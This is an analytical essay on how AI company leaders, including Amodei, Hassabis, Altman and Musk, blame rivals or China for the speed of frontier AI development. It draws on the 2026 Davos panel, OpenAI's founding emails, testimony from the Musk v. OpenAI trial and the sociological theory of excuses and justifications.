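# How AI executives blame competitors and China for their pace

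## What does an AI executive claim when blaming a rival for the pace?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people in the field call both the models and their makers the frontier. The leaders of these companies have warned that the technology could do grave harm, yet they have kept building it at speed. When asked why, they have often pointed to a rival company, unnamed competitors, or China. A statement that gives another party's conduct as the reason for one's own speed is an attribution. Attributions date from the founding of OpenAI in 2015 to the end of 2026, and they matter because each one implies a remedy. Blaming China implies that governments must provide the remedy, through a treaty or through export controls (limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad), while blaming a rival company implies that two chief executives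 might settle the matter between themselves or a regulator might settle it for them.

Most of these statements come from executives at five companies. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who used to work there, co-founded Anthropic and is its chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, the owner of Facebook. Elon Musk founded xAI, which merged with his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and was its chief executive until 5 August 2026. He then became chairman of the laboratory and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president, without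 the title of chief executive. Hassabis was therefore in charge of Google's models when he made his statements in January and July 2026, but not when he made those of that autumn.

### The exchange at Davos

Amodei and Hassabis shared a stage on 20 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The session, scheduled for half an hour (Digital Watch, *The Day After AGI*, 2026), was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, moderated. The two men disagreed about timing. Amodei more or less stood by his forecast that a model would match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027. Hassabis kept to his estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade.

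Hassabis was the first to bring up slowing down. In the World Economic Forum's machine-generated transcript, he responds to a question about a popular backlash by turning to competition, both between the companies and between the United States and China. He wanted international minimum standards for safety. He said a "slightly slower pace" than even he expected might be good, so that society could get this right, "but that would require some coordination." Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own.

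Minton Beddoes then told Amodei that Washington was going as fast as it could while selling chips to China, and that an international research body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, was very far from reality. Amodei said that Anthropic was just one company, working in the environment it found. He repeated his advice to stop selling the chips. Then he wondered aloud why "we" could not slow down to Hassabis's schedule if AGI really was one or two years away.

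"Well, you could just slow down," said Minton Beddoes.

Amodei said they couldn't slow down because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", and an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He said that without chip sales to those adversaries, this would become "a question of competition between me and Demis", which he was very confident the two of them could work out.

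Minton Beddoes's "you" could mean Anthropic alone, in which case she was asking about slowing down without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei answered a harder question. He spoke for a larger "we", apparently the American industry or the country, facing a "they" abroad. Nobody discussed whether Anthropic by itself could spend an extra six months on its next model, and nobody mentioned the other American companies. Even without China, OpenAI, Meta and xAI would still be competing, so the problem would involve more than the two men on stage.

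Earlier in the session, both men had also talked about speed without using China to explain it. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in each of three years, to about $10 billion in 2025, and that things would go well if the company could produce the best models in its chosen areas. Hassabis described restoring the "intensity and focus" of a start-up at Google and getting used to shipping models more and more quickly. These are ordinary commercial reasons for haste, so the geopolitical reason was not the only one they gave, though it may still be true.

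### What has to be true

As a defence of going fast, Amodei's answer needs four premises:

- The rival will not stop.
- My stopping alone would not slow the field enough to matter.
- The world is worse off if the rival leads.
- I would slow down if the rival did.

He stated the first claim and came close to stating the last. He had covered the harm of a Chinese lead elsewhere in the session, and he left his listeners to infer that stopping alone would have little effect.

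Amodei makes two claims when he argues that the rival will not stop, one about China's pace and intentions and the other about the difficulty of enforcing a deal. These are separate because a government might be willing to slow down and still be unable to prove that it had. Evidence on intentions would include Chinese policy, spending and chip supply, and above all the response to any actual proposal. Evidence on enforcement would come from engineers who know whether inspectors could detect a large training run. Hassabis said at Davos that Chinese technology was just months behind American technology, as reported in Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). If he was right, China is able to race, but the size of the gap doesn't show whether it would keep racing if its opponent stopped.

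There was better evidence about Hassabis, the rival in the next chair, and it suggested that he might stop if others did. That same week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered, according to the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which reproduces the exchange from the journalist Robert Wright's newsletter. Before the meeting, he had told an interviewer that it "may be a good thing" if shortages of memory chips and other constraints held progress back, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. Nobody had offered him such a pause, so his answer committed him to nothing, but these public statements still make him a poor example of a competitor who will never stop.

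Nobody at Davos argued for the premise that stopping alone would achieve too little, and it may be the hardest of the four to establish. It depends on how far ahead the company is, how quickly others could reproduce its work, and how they would react. If customers and staff moved to a competitor, the field might barely slow. But rivals also speed each other up. Minton Beddoes reminded her guests that OpenAI had declared a "code red" in the year when Google caught up. If one company's releases alarm another, a company that slows down also takes some pressure off everyone else, and could slow the field by more than its own share of the work.

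The premise is also weaker for stronger companies. A laboratory that trails the frontier by a year can truthfully say that its absence would change little, but this is harder to say for a laboratory that tells customers it has the best models. Amodei also expects models that write code and do AI research to speed up the development of their successors. If he is right, a pause by a leading developer of coding models would remove a source of acceleration, but it would also set that developer back further, because a rival's small lead could compound.

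Judging whether the world would be worse off under a rival's lead requires comparing safety practices, who controls the company, and what its government would do with the technology. Amodei named the Chinese Communist Party among his worries about states misusing AI, and he likened selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea for the sake of Boeing's profits. But he said that Google and Anthropic were both led by researchers, people with hard scientific problems as their "North Star", and that companies of this kind would succeed. By that account a Google lead would be no catastrophe, so the premise that a rival's lead would leave the world worse off supports his case against China but offers little support for one against Hassabis.

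The promise to slow down if the rival did concerns a situation that has not arisen, so the evidence has to be indirect. It can include a commitment written in advance, with a trigger that outsiders can recognise, and the company's conduct when it was well ahead or when a competitor stumbled. An act that requires a large enough sacrifice from the speaker is some evidence of sincerity, and better evidence than either man's good humour on a panel. Anthropic's change to its safety policy in February 2026, a month after Davos, is also part of the evidence.

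Amodei himself may have given a reason for doubt. At Davos he previewed *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI. He published it six days later, going by the date in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). Quartz summarized its thesis as the prize is so glittering that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. The wording is the reporter's, but if it is a fair reading, it applies to Amodei and Hassabis too, and is hard to reconcile with the confidence that the two of them could work things out.

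Game theory shows why this last premise matters. Suppose two developers can each slow down or race. Each believes a rival's lead is bad, so the worst outcome for either is to slow down while the other races. If both would rather slow down together than race ahead alone, they are in an assurance game. Each will slow down once convinced that the other will, so good information may be enough to bring about a joint slowdown. If both would rather race ahead alone, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each then does better by racing whatever the other does, and only an enforceable agreement can stop them. Amodei spoke as though he were in a prisoner's dilemma with China and an assurance game with Hassabis. He may be right, but the only reason he gave for the difference was his confidence in Hassabis.

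### Excuse and justification

Sociologists have terms for this sort of talk. *Accounts* (Scott and Lyman, 1968) examines what people say when someone questions their conduct. An account, in the definition quoted in *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017), is a statement "to explain unanticipated or untoward behavior". The two main kinds are excuses and justifications. In an excuse, the speaker admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility, while in a justification the speaker accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad. Scott and Lyman give the example of a soldier who has killed in combat. He offers an excuse if he says that killing is wrong but he was under orders, and a justification if he says that the dead were enemies who deserved it.

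For an AI executive, the excuse is "I had no choice" and the justification is "it is better that I do it". Amodei's "we can't" has the form of an excuse, of the kind Scott and Lyman call scapegoating, in which someone presents the questioned behaviour as a response to someone else's behaviour. As a technical term, it doesn't imply that the other party is innocent. His comparison of chips with nuclear weapons leans towards a justification, since it suggests that staying ahead of China is good, whatever one would prefer in a calmer world.

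An excuse fails if the speaker had a choice, for example if a release could have waited or no competitor's move required a training run, while a justification fails if the speaker's action didn't improve the result. An executive who says the race compels him should welcome a rule that binds every competitor equally, because it would remove the compulsion. An executive who thinks it better to be in front has no such reason to welcome the rule, and may accept a slowdown only if it preserves the lead. Scott and Lyman note that people can use both an excuse and a justification for the same act. This lets an executive switch between them. When pressed on whether he had a choice, he can talk about the dangers of a Chinese lead, and when pressed on the dangers of his own product, he can say that he would rather go slower.

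An appeal to patriotism can be a justification or an excuse. It is usually a justification, because the speaker claims that the act served people to whom they owe loyalty. Scott and Lyman add in a footnote that such an appeal becomes an excuse if the speaker admits the act was wrong but refuses to take all the blame. "We must win for America" and "we would stop if it weren't for the threat to America" therefore make different claims, though both appeal to patriotism.

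On this theory, listeners accept an account when it fits what everyone in their circle already takes for granted. "Family problems" can explain why a man drinks, why he is depressed and why he has not married, and it tends to end the questioning because everyone knows that families cause problems. China can serve as the same kind of answer among officials and investors who take a contest with China for granted. Digital Watch accepted the two men's account in its summary of the Davos session. It took them at their word that they wanted more time, and inferred that competitive pressure, rather than a real desire for speed, drives the timelines. The summary also says that both men called for limits on chip sales to China, although only Amodei did so in the exchange about slowing down.

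Whether people accept an excuse also depends on the stakes. Scott and Lyman observe that people will forgive a careless accident that drowns a pet turtle but not one that drowns a baby. Amodei spoke at Davos of "immense and grave risks", and an excuse that would be enough for a rushed phone app isn't enough for risks like these. The more danger executives describe, the more proof they need that their pace is necessary.

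### Whom they blame, and how to test it

A listener can check an accusation more easily when it is against a named firm, because the firm can reply and its record can be compared with the charge. Unnamed competitors cannot reply, and no single company can refute the claim that "others" would carry on regardless, even by stopping. China is named, but the name covers a government and a number of companies with their own plans, and none of them was on the panel to reply. Hassabis cited two of these targets in a single sentence at Davos when he spoke of competition between the companies and between the two countries. Amodei moved from China to a named firm within one answer, and his tone changed from alarm to confidence.

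Three tests help to sort such statements. One is consistency, or whether the executive gives the same reason and blames the same culprit from one occasion to the next. A change can be reasonable because the facts change too. The Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the industry a year before Davos, and an executive who started to worry about China at that point was responding to news. A change is more suspicious when the culprit varies with the audience, or when the old culprit no longer applies but the pace stays the same. Amodei told Minton Beddoes that his policy recommendations had not changed, which can be checked against his dated statements.

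The test of self-interest is whether a claim supports something the speaker wants anyway. Amodei's does, in part. A ban on chip sales would hold back Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic, and his explanation as a whole lets a fast-growing company, which was then raising money, continue as it was. But recommending the ban also set him against the American administration's policy, which was unlikely to please the government. A self-serving claim can still be true, but the speaker's word alone is weaker evidence for it.

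A statement is addressed to a rival only if it makes an offer the rival could accept. Such an offer needs a recipient, a condition, and a way to check that both sides comply. Without these, "I would slow down if they did" describes the speaker's feelings and gives the rival nothing to accept. At Davos, Amodei made no offer to China, and he addressed his demand about chips to Washington. Hassabis heard Amodei name him, but he could not meet the condition, an end to chip sales, and Amodei did not say what Anthropic would do if it were met, for how long, or who would verify it. Hassabis also wished for "some coordination" but did not address that wish to anyone.

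Six months later, in July 2026, Hassabis came closer to making an offer that competitors could accept. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that he proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the frontier laboratories could coordinate a slowdown. The plan identifies who would slow down and under what condition, and it provides part of a way to judge whether that condition has been met. But no competitor could have accepted it on the day he published it, because the United States government would first have to set up the standards body.

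## Whom have Elon Musk and Sam Altman blamed?

Checking whether an executive's reasons are consistent requires a long record, and Musk and Altman have the longest. They named a rival as their reason for building AI before they founded OpenAI. Many of their private emails are public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jury did not rule on anyone's motives for building AI, but both men had to testify about theirs.

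### Someone other than Google

In the spring of 2015, Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, and Google had owned DeepMind for a little over a year. On 25 May, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and said they would obviously comply with all regulation and aggressively support it. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Altman's email.

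Altman's message contains two of the premises needed to defend speed. He thinks nobody can stop AI, which means the rival won't stop, and he implies that the world would be worse off if Google led. He doesn't say what he would do if Google slowed down, and he doesn't address timing. A new, well-funded laboratory that means to be first could bring the date forward, but Altman writes that AI is "going to happen anyway", as if it would arrive on the same schedule whoever built it. He did mean to be first. In June he described the mission to Musk as creating "the first general AI" and using it for individual empowerment, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk answered, "Agree on all."

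Musk has given two reasons for not leaving AI to Google. He told Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that OpenAI existed because of late-night conversations with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who in Musk's view did not take AI safety seriously enough. In a February 2016 email, he was more worried about power. He wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His trial testimony was closer to the second reason, as he said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

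The complaint that Google was careless called for a more careful developer or a regulator, while the complaint that it was too powerful called for several laboratories of similar strength. But those laboratories might hurry to keep up with one another and all become less careful.

The founders seem to have meant what they said about competition, because they kept changing their plans in response to it when they wrote to colleagues about money and hiring. Musk rejected a planned announcement of $100 million in funding because it would sound hopeless next to what Google or Facebook was spending, and told Brockman to say $1 billion. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI went public with its plans, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the team, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk told Brockman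 to offer even more, since they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

Believing in a threat doesn't make the estimate of it right. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Musk put the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" within two or three years at probably more than 10%. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result in six to nine months. Overestimating competitors is sensible advice for a start-up but a bad rule for a safety argument, because a developer who always overestimates a rival will always go faster than the rival requires. If the rival follows the same rule, both will be reacting to an exaggerated threat.

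### China, Tesla and the end of the partnership

OpenAI published that email and many others in December 2024, during the lawsuit, to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. OpenAI chose emails that support its case, but they are dated and mostly in Musk's own words, and they show how the reasons accumulated.

In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that to be "in the business of building safe AGI", the laboratory would need to produce the best results in the field every year, go from 600 to 5,000 GPUs (specialised chips) as soon as possible, and have "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He estimated that the hardware would eventually cost less than $10 billion, and that Google Brain, another of Google's AI teams, had around 100,000 GPUs. On 13 July Brockman noted after a meeting that Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, and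 that he and Sutskever agreed.

Eight days later Musk forwarded them a *New York Times* article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed completely and outlined a path that started with a nonprofit, moved to a for-profit company that would also make hardware, and ended with a government project.

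The word "another" is accurate, because Musk was already leaning towards a company before he brought up China as a further reason for one. The China argument could have been sound, but it cannot have changed his mind, and it supported the opposite course equally well. If China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, one response was to develop less of it or to guard it better.

Negotiations over the company broke down in September. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and initial control. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that the goal of OpenAI was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one, so it was a bad idea to set up a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Musk had used the same argument to explain OpenAI's founding seventeen months earlier, when he told a reporter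 that he and the others created it to keep AI from being controlled by "any one company or person". If that is the reason for opposing Google, it is also a reason for opposing anyone who asks for control in order to stop Google, however good his intentions.

In January 2018 Musk again pointed to Google, the original rival. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that without immediate and dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". He could think of only two remedies, a major expansion of OpenAI or a major expansion of AI at his car company Tesla, and was open to doing both. Brockman replied that he also wanted to expand, but he set a limit that appears nowhere in Musk's emails. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and OpenAI should make clear that it was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire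 race". That April OpenAI published a charter promising that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it.

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. Josh Achiam, who later became OpenAI's chief futurist, testified about the staff meeting at which Musk said goodbye. Achiam understood Musk to want to build AGI "very fast" because he feared that anyone else who got it would do the wrong thing with it, KTVU reported. When Achiam told him in front of everyone that this was unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass". Achiam was testifying for OpenAI, in which he owns a stake of more than $50 million, and was recalling a quarrel from eight years before. But his account agrees with an email shown in court that Musk wrote at the time to Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve. Musk wrote that he had "lost confidence" that OpenAI could be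 an effective counterweight to DeepMind and would try through Tesla, according to The Verge's report *Musk says xAI probably won’t be the first to get to AGI*.

At the end of that year Musk wrote that without dramatic change OpenAI had a zero per cent chance, "Not 1%", of being relevant to Google. He said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". A laboratory that is far behind cannot act as a counterweight, so anyone who builds AI to balance a company he fears has a reason to hurry, because he has to match that company's pace.

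### xAI and the letter asking for a pause

By early 2023, OpenAI had become the leader in the field. It had released ChatGPT the previous November, and Microsoft had announced another $10 billion of investment in the company. Musk had no part in either.

- **9 March 2023:** Musk incorporates xAI in Nevada.
- **14 March:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, then the most capable model available to the public.
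- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, publishes an open letter with Musk among the signatories. It asks all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asks governments to impose a moratorium if they don't.
- **17 April:** Musk tells Carlson that he will create a "third option" alongside OpenAI, which he calls closed, profit-seeking and closely allied with Microsoft, and Google.
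- **July:** Musk launches xAI in public. He says that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause doesn't seem realistic, and that one can be "a spectator or a participant".
- **November:** xAI releases its first chatbot, Grok.

Musk said later that he had signed the letter knowing it would be futile.

On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk in court why he had not disclosed his new company, xAI, when he signed the open letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatures, as Robertson (2026) reported for The Verge in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Robertson reports that Musk signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, but the incorporation date means he signed afterwards, unless he did so nearly two weeks before the letter came out. In either case, he was asking other AI developers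 to stop at about the time he was setting up his own AI company.

That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a person can want everyone to stop, expect that they won't, and prepare for the likelier outcome. Most of the executives in this history profess this conditional restraint, wanting to slow down only if rivals do the same. That attitude would also explain the order of events, since someone who thought the letter futile had no reason to wait for a response.

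But this reading makes Musk consistent only if his signature meant little. The letter called for a pause that was public, verifiable and binding on every major developer. Musk was about to become one of those developers, and he could easily have said so and pledged his own company to the terms. The letter covered only systems stronger than GPT-4, and xAI had no system at all. Six months from 22 March would have ended in September, before Grok appeared. So the pause would have held back OpenAI while leaving xAI free to hire staff, buy chips and train its first model. Readers who took Musk for a worried outsider needed to know about his plans to judge his advice. His answer in court, that the letter was not binding, doesn't explain why he kept those plans from them.

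The July statement contains both an excuse, in the claim that a pause was unrealistic, and a justification, in the phrase "a spectator or a participant". The justification is weak as it stands because it leaves out other things a very rich man can do about a technology he fears, such as funding safety research, lobbying for the moratorium that the letter had requested, or paying for independent testing. Whether joining in was better than any of these depends on what xAI would do differently.

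His testimony hurt him on that point. When Savitt asked what he knew about safety at OpenAI, Musk replied that the company could not be safe because it sought a profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The next day he confirmed that xAI is a for-profit business and that it had not released its most current models openly, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. Asked why he had never set up another nonprofit to pursue AGI, he said that he had already created one, OpenAI: "Why would I create another one?" The reply went over well in the courtroom. It explains why he did not start a second charity, but if seeking profit makes a laboratory unsafe, xAI is unsafe too. In KTVU's more favorable account of his testimony, he accepts that a nonprofit may own a profit-making arm and objects only to the arm outgrowing the charity. That complaint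 about OpenAI's structure is coherent, but it gives no reason to expect a company with no charity above it to be safer.

Musk's lawyer wanted the jury to hear expert evidence on whether AI could wipe out humanity. "We all could die," he told the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She found it "ironic" that his client, "despite these risks, is creating a company that's in the exact same space" (Reuters, *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit*, 2026). She excluded the evidence and told both sides not to discuss the dangers of AI, remarking that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands" (Ortutay, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026). Her comment about irony only partly answers Musk's argument, because someone who thinks AI is dangerous and unstoppable has a reason to build it if he would build it better than others.

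### Altman from careless developers to authoritarian states

Altman's public explanations start from the same premise as his 2015 email, that AI is coming whatever any one company does, but the party he warns about has changed several times.

In March 2023, days after the release of GPT-4, Altman told ABC News that OpenAI would not be the only creator of this technology and that other people, whom he did not name, would not put the same safety limits on it. That May, he proposed to a Senate judiciary subcommittee that a new federal agency license the most capable models, with the power to revoke a licence. Licensing would be a reasonable way to restrain careless American developers, and it would have applied to OpenAI too. In June, he asked a conference in Beijing for Chinese help with AI safety.

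Altman also gave a reason for speed that blamed no one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay, he wrote that a gradual arrival of AGI would be safer than a sudden one, and he argued in a note that starting early might make it gradual. If developers hold back while chips improve and accumulate, the first company to resume could use all the spare computing power at once, and capabilities would jump. If developers start early, the available hardware limits how fast they can progress. Altman also wrote in the essay that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models.

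This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on having rivals. But it is about the danger of plentiful chips, so anyone who holds it should be wary of making them more plentiful. A year later, in February 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors about expanding the world's chip production, at a cost of up to $7 trillion. He may have thought by then that demand would absorb any number of chips as soon as they were made. Even so, a plan on that scale is hard to reconcile with the reason he had given for starting early.

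Altman changed whom he blamed in an article about who will control the future of AI, which *The Washington Post* published on 25 July 2024. He presented a choice between a democratic vision, in which the United States and its allies lead and spread the benefits, and an authoritarian one, in which states or movements with other values use AI to extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He used Vladimir Putin and the Chinese government as examples of the danger. He called for better security, far more data centres and power plants, rules on exporting the technology, and new international norms, and said that setting those norms would mean talking to China.

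The article makes the same basic argument as Altman's 2015 email, that someone will build AI, so it had better be us. In the email, Altman wanted to keep AI out of the hands of one American company, Google. In the article, "us" means a group of countries, which puts Google on the same side as OpenAI, and by that standard any leading American laboratory would do. The article also turned a corporate decision into a national one, so that a slower OpenAI would mean a weaker America. OpenAI's December 2024 reply to Musk's lawsuit, a post about a quarrel between co-founders, also says that it is "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI".

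On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", two months after OpenAI had built a policy submission to the White House around competition with China. He said that some rules were necessary and asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down". When the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked what would happen if America copied Europe and made developers seek approval in advance, Altman said that it would be "disastrous", although two years earlier he had recommended licensing, a form of advance approval. He told the senators that American models were the best in the world, but that it was hard to say by how much and the lead was not a huge amount of time.

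Altman testified in May 2026 that moving to a for-profit structure was the only way for OpenAI to raise the money its work required, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He was answering the charge that he had stolen a charity, and he mentioned neither careless developers nor China in explaining how OpenAI had grown. Musk's lawyer said that other nonprofits raise billions, and that Stanford University had recently raised more than $3 billion in a year. Altman replied that he knew nothing about Stanford, and that he did not believe anything he could have done would have put much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit.

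How much capital OpenAI needed depended on which rival it wanted to match. Sutskever's 2017 memo compared OpenAI's hardware with Google's, and Musk's "billions per year" was what he said OpenAI needed to be relevant to Google. Kevin Scott, chief technology officer of Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had taken an interest in OpenAI when Google's chips and AI advances were leaving Microsoft and others behind.

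Asked that day what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's technology, Altman said that Microsoft may sell only what OpenAI decides to sell, and that it would not get anything OpenAI held back for safety reasons. By his account, then, OpenAI's best-known backer cannot force it to release anything. OpenAI might still lose ground to competitors by waiting, but that would not mean it has no choice about its pace.

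### What a changed field can explain

The best defence of both men is that AI changed so much between 2015 and 2026 that anyone paying attention would have changed their reasons. Google was dominant when they founded OpenAI but no longer was in early 2023. Chinese developers were far behind at first and then came close, and the cost of a leading model rose from millions of dollars to billions.

Musk's change of target easily meets this standard. He blamed Google while Google led, and he added OpenAI once it had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Microsoft's money. His complaint has hardly changed in eleven years. He argues that whoever is ahead has too much power or takes too little care, and that someone should balance them. He has been much less consistent about the safeguards than about the danger, and events can't explain the exception he makes for himself. Nothing that happened between 2015 and 2023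 made a profit-seeking laboratory under one man's control safer, and he had sought that arrangement for OpenAI in 2017 before he criticised OpenAI for something like it.

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 is a good explanation for the attention Altman gave to China that May, but his article on authoritarian AI had come out six months before that success. As evidence of foreign ambition, the article gave only Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world and Beijing's aim of leading by 2030, both from 2017. Beijing's aim was in the plan that Musk had forwarded to Brockman and Sutskever. Altman may have had better and more recent evidence in mind, since Chinese models were improving through 2024 and Washington had been restricting chip sales since 2022. But the evidence he published was already available in 2018, and in 2023 he was still talking mainly about careless developers.

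Altman's change on licensing is harder to defend. In 2023 he had warned about developers without safety limits, and two years later there were more of them, with stronger models. A licence does bind American companies and not Chinese ones, so its disadvantages grow as China catches up. But if those developers justified a licensing agency when GPT-4 was new, Altman could have responded to closer Chinese competition by asking for an agency that worked fast or exempted more models. He might have concluded that any such agency would be slow and clumsy, as many critics of his proposal had said, which would be a respectable reason to change his mind but one unrelated to rivals.

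The purpose of each hearing offers a simpler explanation for some of this. The subcommittee in 2023 was examining how to oversee AI, the committee in 2025 was examining how to win with it, and Altman gave each a reason that fitted its hearing. Brockman and Sutskever had made a similar complaint to him in 2017. They wrote that they could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, because "your stated reasons have changed". Their remark was about his job and proves nothing about China, though it came from two people who wanted to keep working with him.

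### Each company as the reason for the next

Musk and Altman created OpenAI because of Google. Musk turned to Tesla because OpenAI could not keep up with Google, and he created xAI because of both OpenAI and Google. Amodei and six others had meanwhile left OpenAI to found Anthropic, also treating the existing companies as a reason to start another.

The argument is easy to reuse because a founder only has to believe that AI is coming regardless, that the wrong people are ahead, and that he would do better. The first belief is the same for every founder, and it becomes truer as more companies join. In 2015, Altman was guessing when he said that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. By 2023, Musk could cite several well-funded laboratories as proof that a pause was unrealistic, and he had helped start one of them. None of this makes any single founder wrong.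 If OpenAI had never existed, Google might have built the same systems a few years later with nobody to check it, and people who fear concentrated power could reasonably call that worse. But the same argument would justify a tenth laboratory as well as a second, so it never gives anyone a reason to stop.

Musk testified that xAI had used OpenAI's models in training its own, which he called "standard practice", Reuters reported. Secrecy is one way to prevent that. OpenAI's lawyers said in their closing argument that the company had dropped the words "open source" from its stated mission to avoid speeding up its competitors, according to KTVU's summary. If that was the motive, fear of rivals first led OpenAI's founders to promise openness in 2015 and later led the company to keep its work closed.

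Musk told the court that xAI was one of several companies working towards AGI and probably would not be the first to get there. Its founding purpose, to be a counterweight, didn't require it to be first. Less than four months later, SpaceX closed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, and Musk spoke to its staff. Five unnamed insiders described the meeting to The Information, and *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relayed their account. Musk reportedly said that Tesla and SpaceX were dominant in their fields while xAI had "fallen behind", that he wasn't used to losing, and that Cursor's staff were his way of catching up. In Pearl's account, the companies to catch were OpenAI and especially Anthropic, and there is no mention of safety or the concentration of power. Musk and Altman both spoke about pace again in September, by which time their rivals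 were saying publicly that it should slow.

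## Whom has Anthropic blamed, and what has it made conditional on its rivals?

Anthropic's first complaint was about OpenAI. Citing several former employees, Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders neglected safety and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. That complaint alone didn't require a second company, since the founders could have started a research institute or lobbied for a regulator. To justify training their own frontier models, they also needed the belief behind OpenAI's founding, that AI was coming anyway, and they concluded from it that careful developers should be among the leaders.

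In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, Amodei (2026) explains how he came to believe this. People used to ask him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as though the chance of disaster were fixed. He thought the risk depended on safeguards, training, and whether a developer would hold a model back. Since a sizable number of organisations could build powerful AI, he reasoned, a company that built it well could reduce the total risk below "what it would be if we didn't exist".

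To meet that demanding standard, Anthropic has to make its own models safer than the ones its customers would otherwise use, or make its rivals more careful, and the gain has to outweigh the harm it does by speeding up the field.

Anthropic once held back on its own. In a statement of its views from March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It offered Claude to customers only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI had meanwhile released ChatGPT and won the public's attention. The delay looks like a costly signal, but it also shows the limits of unilateral restraint, because the rush that Anthropic had declined to start began within the year anyway.

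### The race to the top

Anthropic uses the term "race to the top" for competition that pushes companies towards safer practices. Amodei argues that competitors can copy safety methods once Anthropic publishes them, that other companies adopt responsible practices because these attract talented people, and that detailed reports on risk help the public oversee the whole industry. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

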